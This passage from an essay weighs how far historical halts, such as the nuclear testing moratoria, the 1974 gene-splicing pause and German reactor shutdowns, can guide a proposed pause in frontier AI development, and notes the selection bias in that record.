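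The AI case most resembles the first moratorium. The rivals are few and powerful, each believes that large gains are close, the work has military uses, and a participant can secretly prepare to restart. A participant could also cite progress by developers outside the agreement as an excuse, as with France's tests. A pause that covers only American companies would leave out developers far more capable in AI than France was in nuclear weapons in 1960. Small violations would also be harder to detect in AI, because a better training method leaves even less trace than a small explosion.

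A pause in frontier AI development resembles the American moratorium on nuclear testing in the 1990s in one way, because a leader that holds back also makes it harder for its rivals to catch up. But by 1993 the Americans had learned most of what they could from testing. Nobody at a frontier AI company thinks that is true of training, and no company has a substitute for training as good as the one the weapons laboratories received for testing.

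Like the biologists who paused gene splicing in 1974, AI researchers are a small community in which many of the leading people know each other, and in July 2026 over a thousand of them signed the same letter. But AI lacks the other conditions that made the biologists' halt easy, since there was hardly any money in gene splicing at the time and one public agency funded much of the work. A government could end the virus experiments by withholding grants, but frontier developers raise their own money, so a funding pause would barely affect them. German reactors are an even weaker comparison, because they can't move abroad and an idle reactor doesn't fall behind a Chinese one. Public opinion on AI leans the same way as German opinion did on nuclear power, but less strongly, and German voters had a party and an election through which to act on it.

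### What five cases cannot show

One of the five halts collapsed. Even if the five were a random sample, that result would be compatible with a true rate of collapse anywhere between about 0.5% and 72%. They are not random, because they are famous, well documented and mostly American. Two also concern the same activity, and memories of the earlier one partly shaped the later one. Adding Gorbachev's halt of 1985, which ended under pressure from his military, makes the count two collapses in six. Also adding the flu researchers' voluntary halt of 2012, which did not collapse, makes it two in seven.

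The labels are also debatable. The first test moratorium continued for 20 months past its deadline, which is longer than most proposed AI pauses would last in total. Someone who wanted 18 months without tests would call it a success.

The most serious gap in this record is the absence of halts that people proposed but never carried out. In 1952 a panel of advisers chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer suggested that the United States postpone its first hydrogen bomb test and seek an agreement with the Soviet Union that neither country would test one. The government went ahead on 1 November, and the Soviet Union tested its first true hydrogen bomb three years later. The six-month AI pause that thousands of people requested in 2023 was not carried out either. Governments and scientists are more likely to start a halt when rivalry is mild or waiting has few drawbacks, so the halts in the record probably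 lasted longer than the rejected ones would have. A pause on frontier AI during intense competition would resemble the rejected proposals at least as much as the five halts that went ahead.
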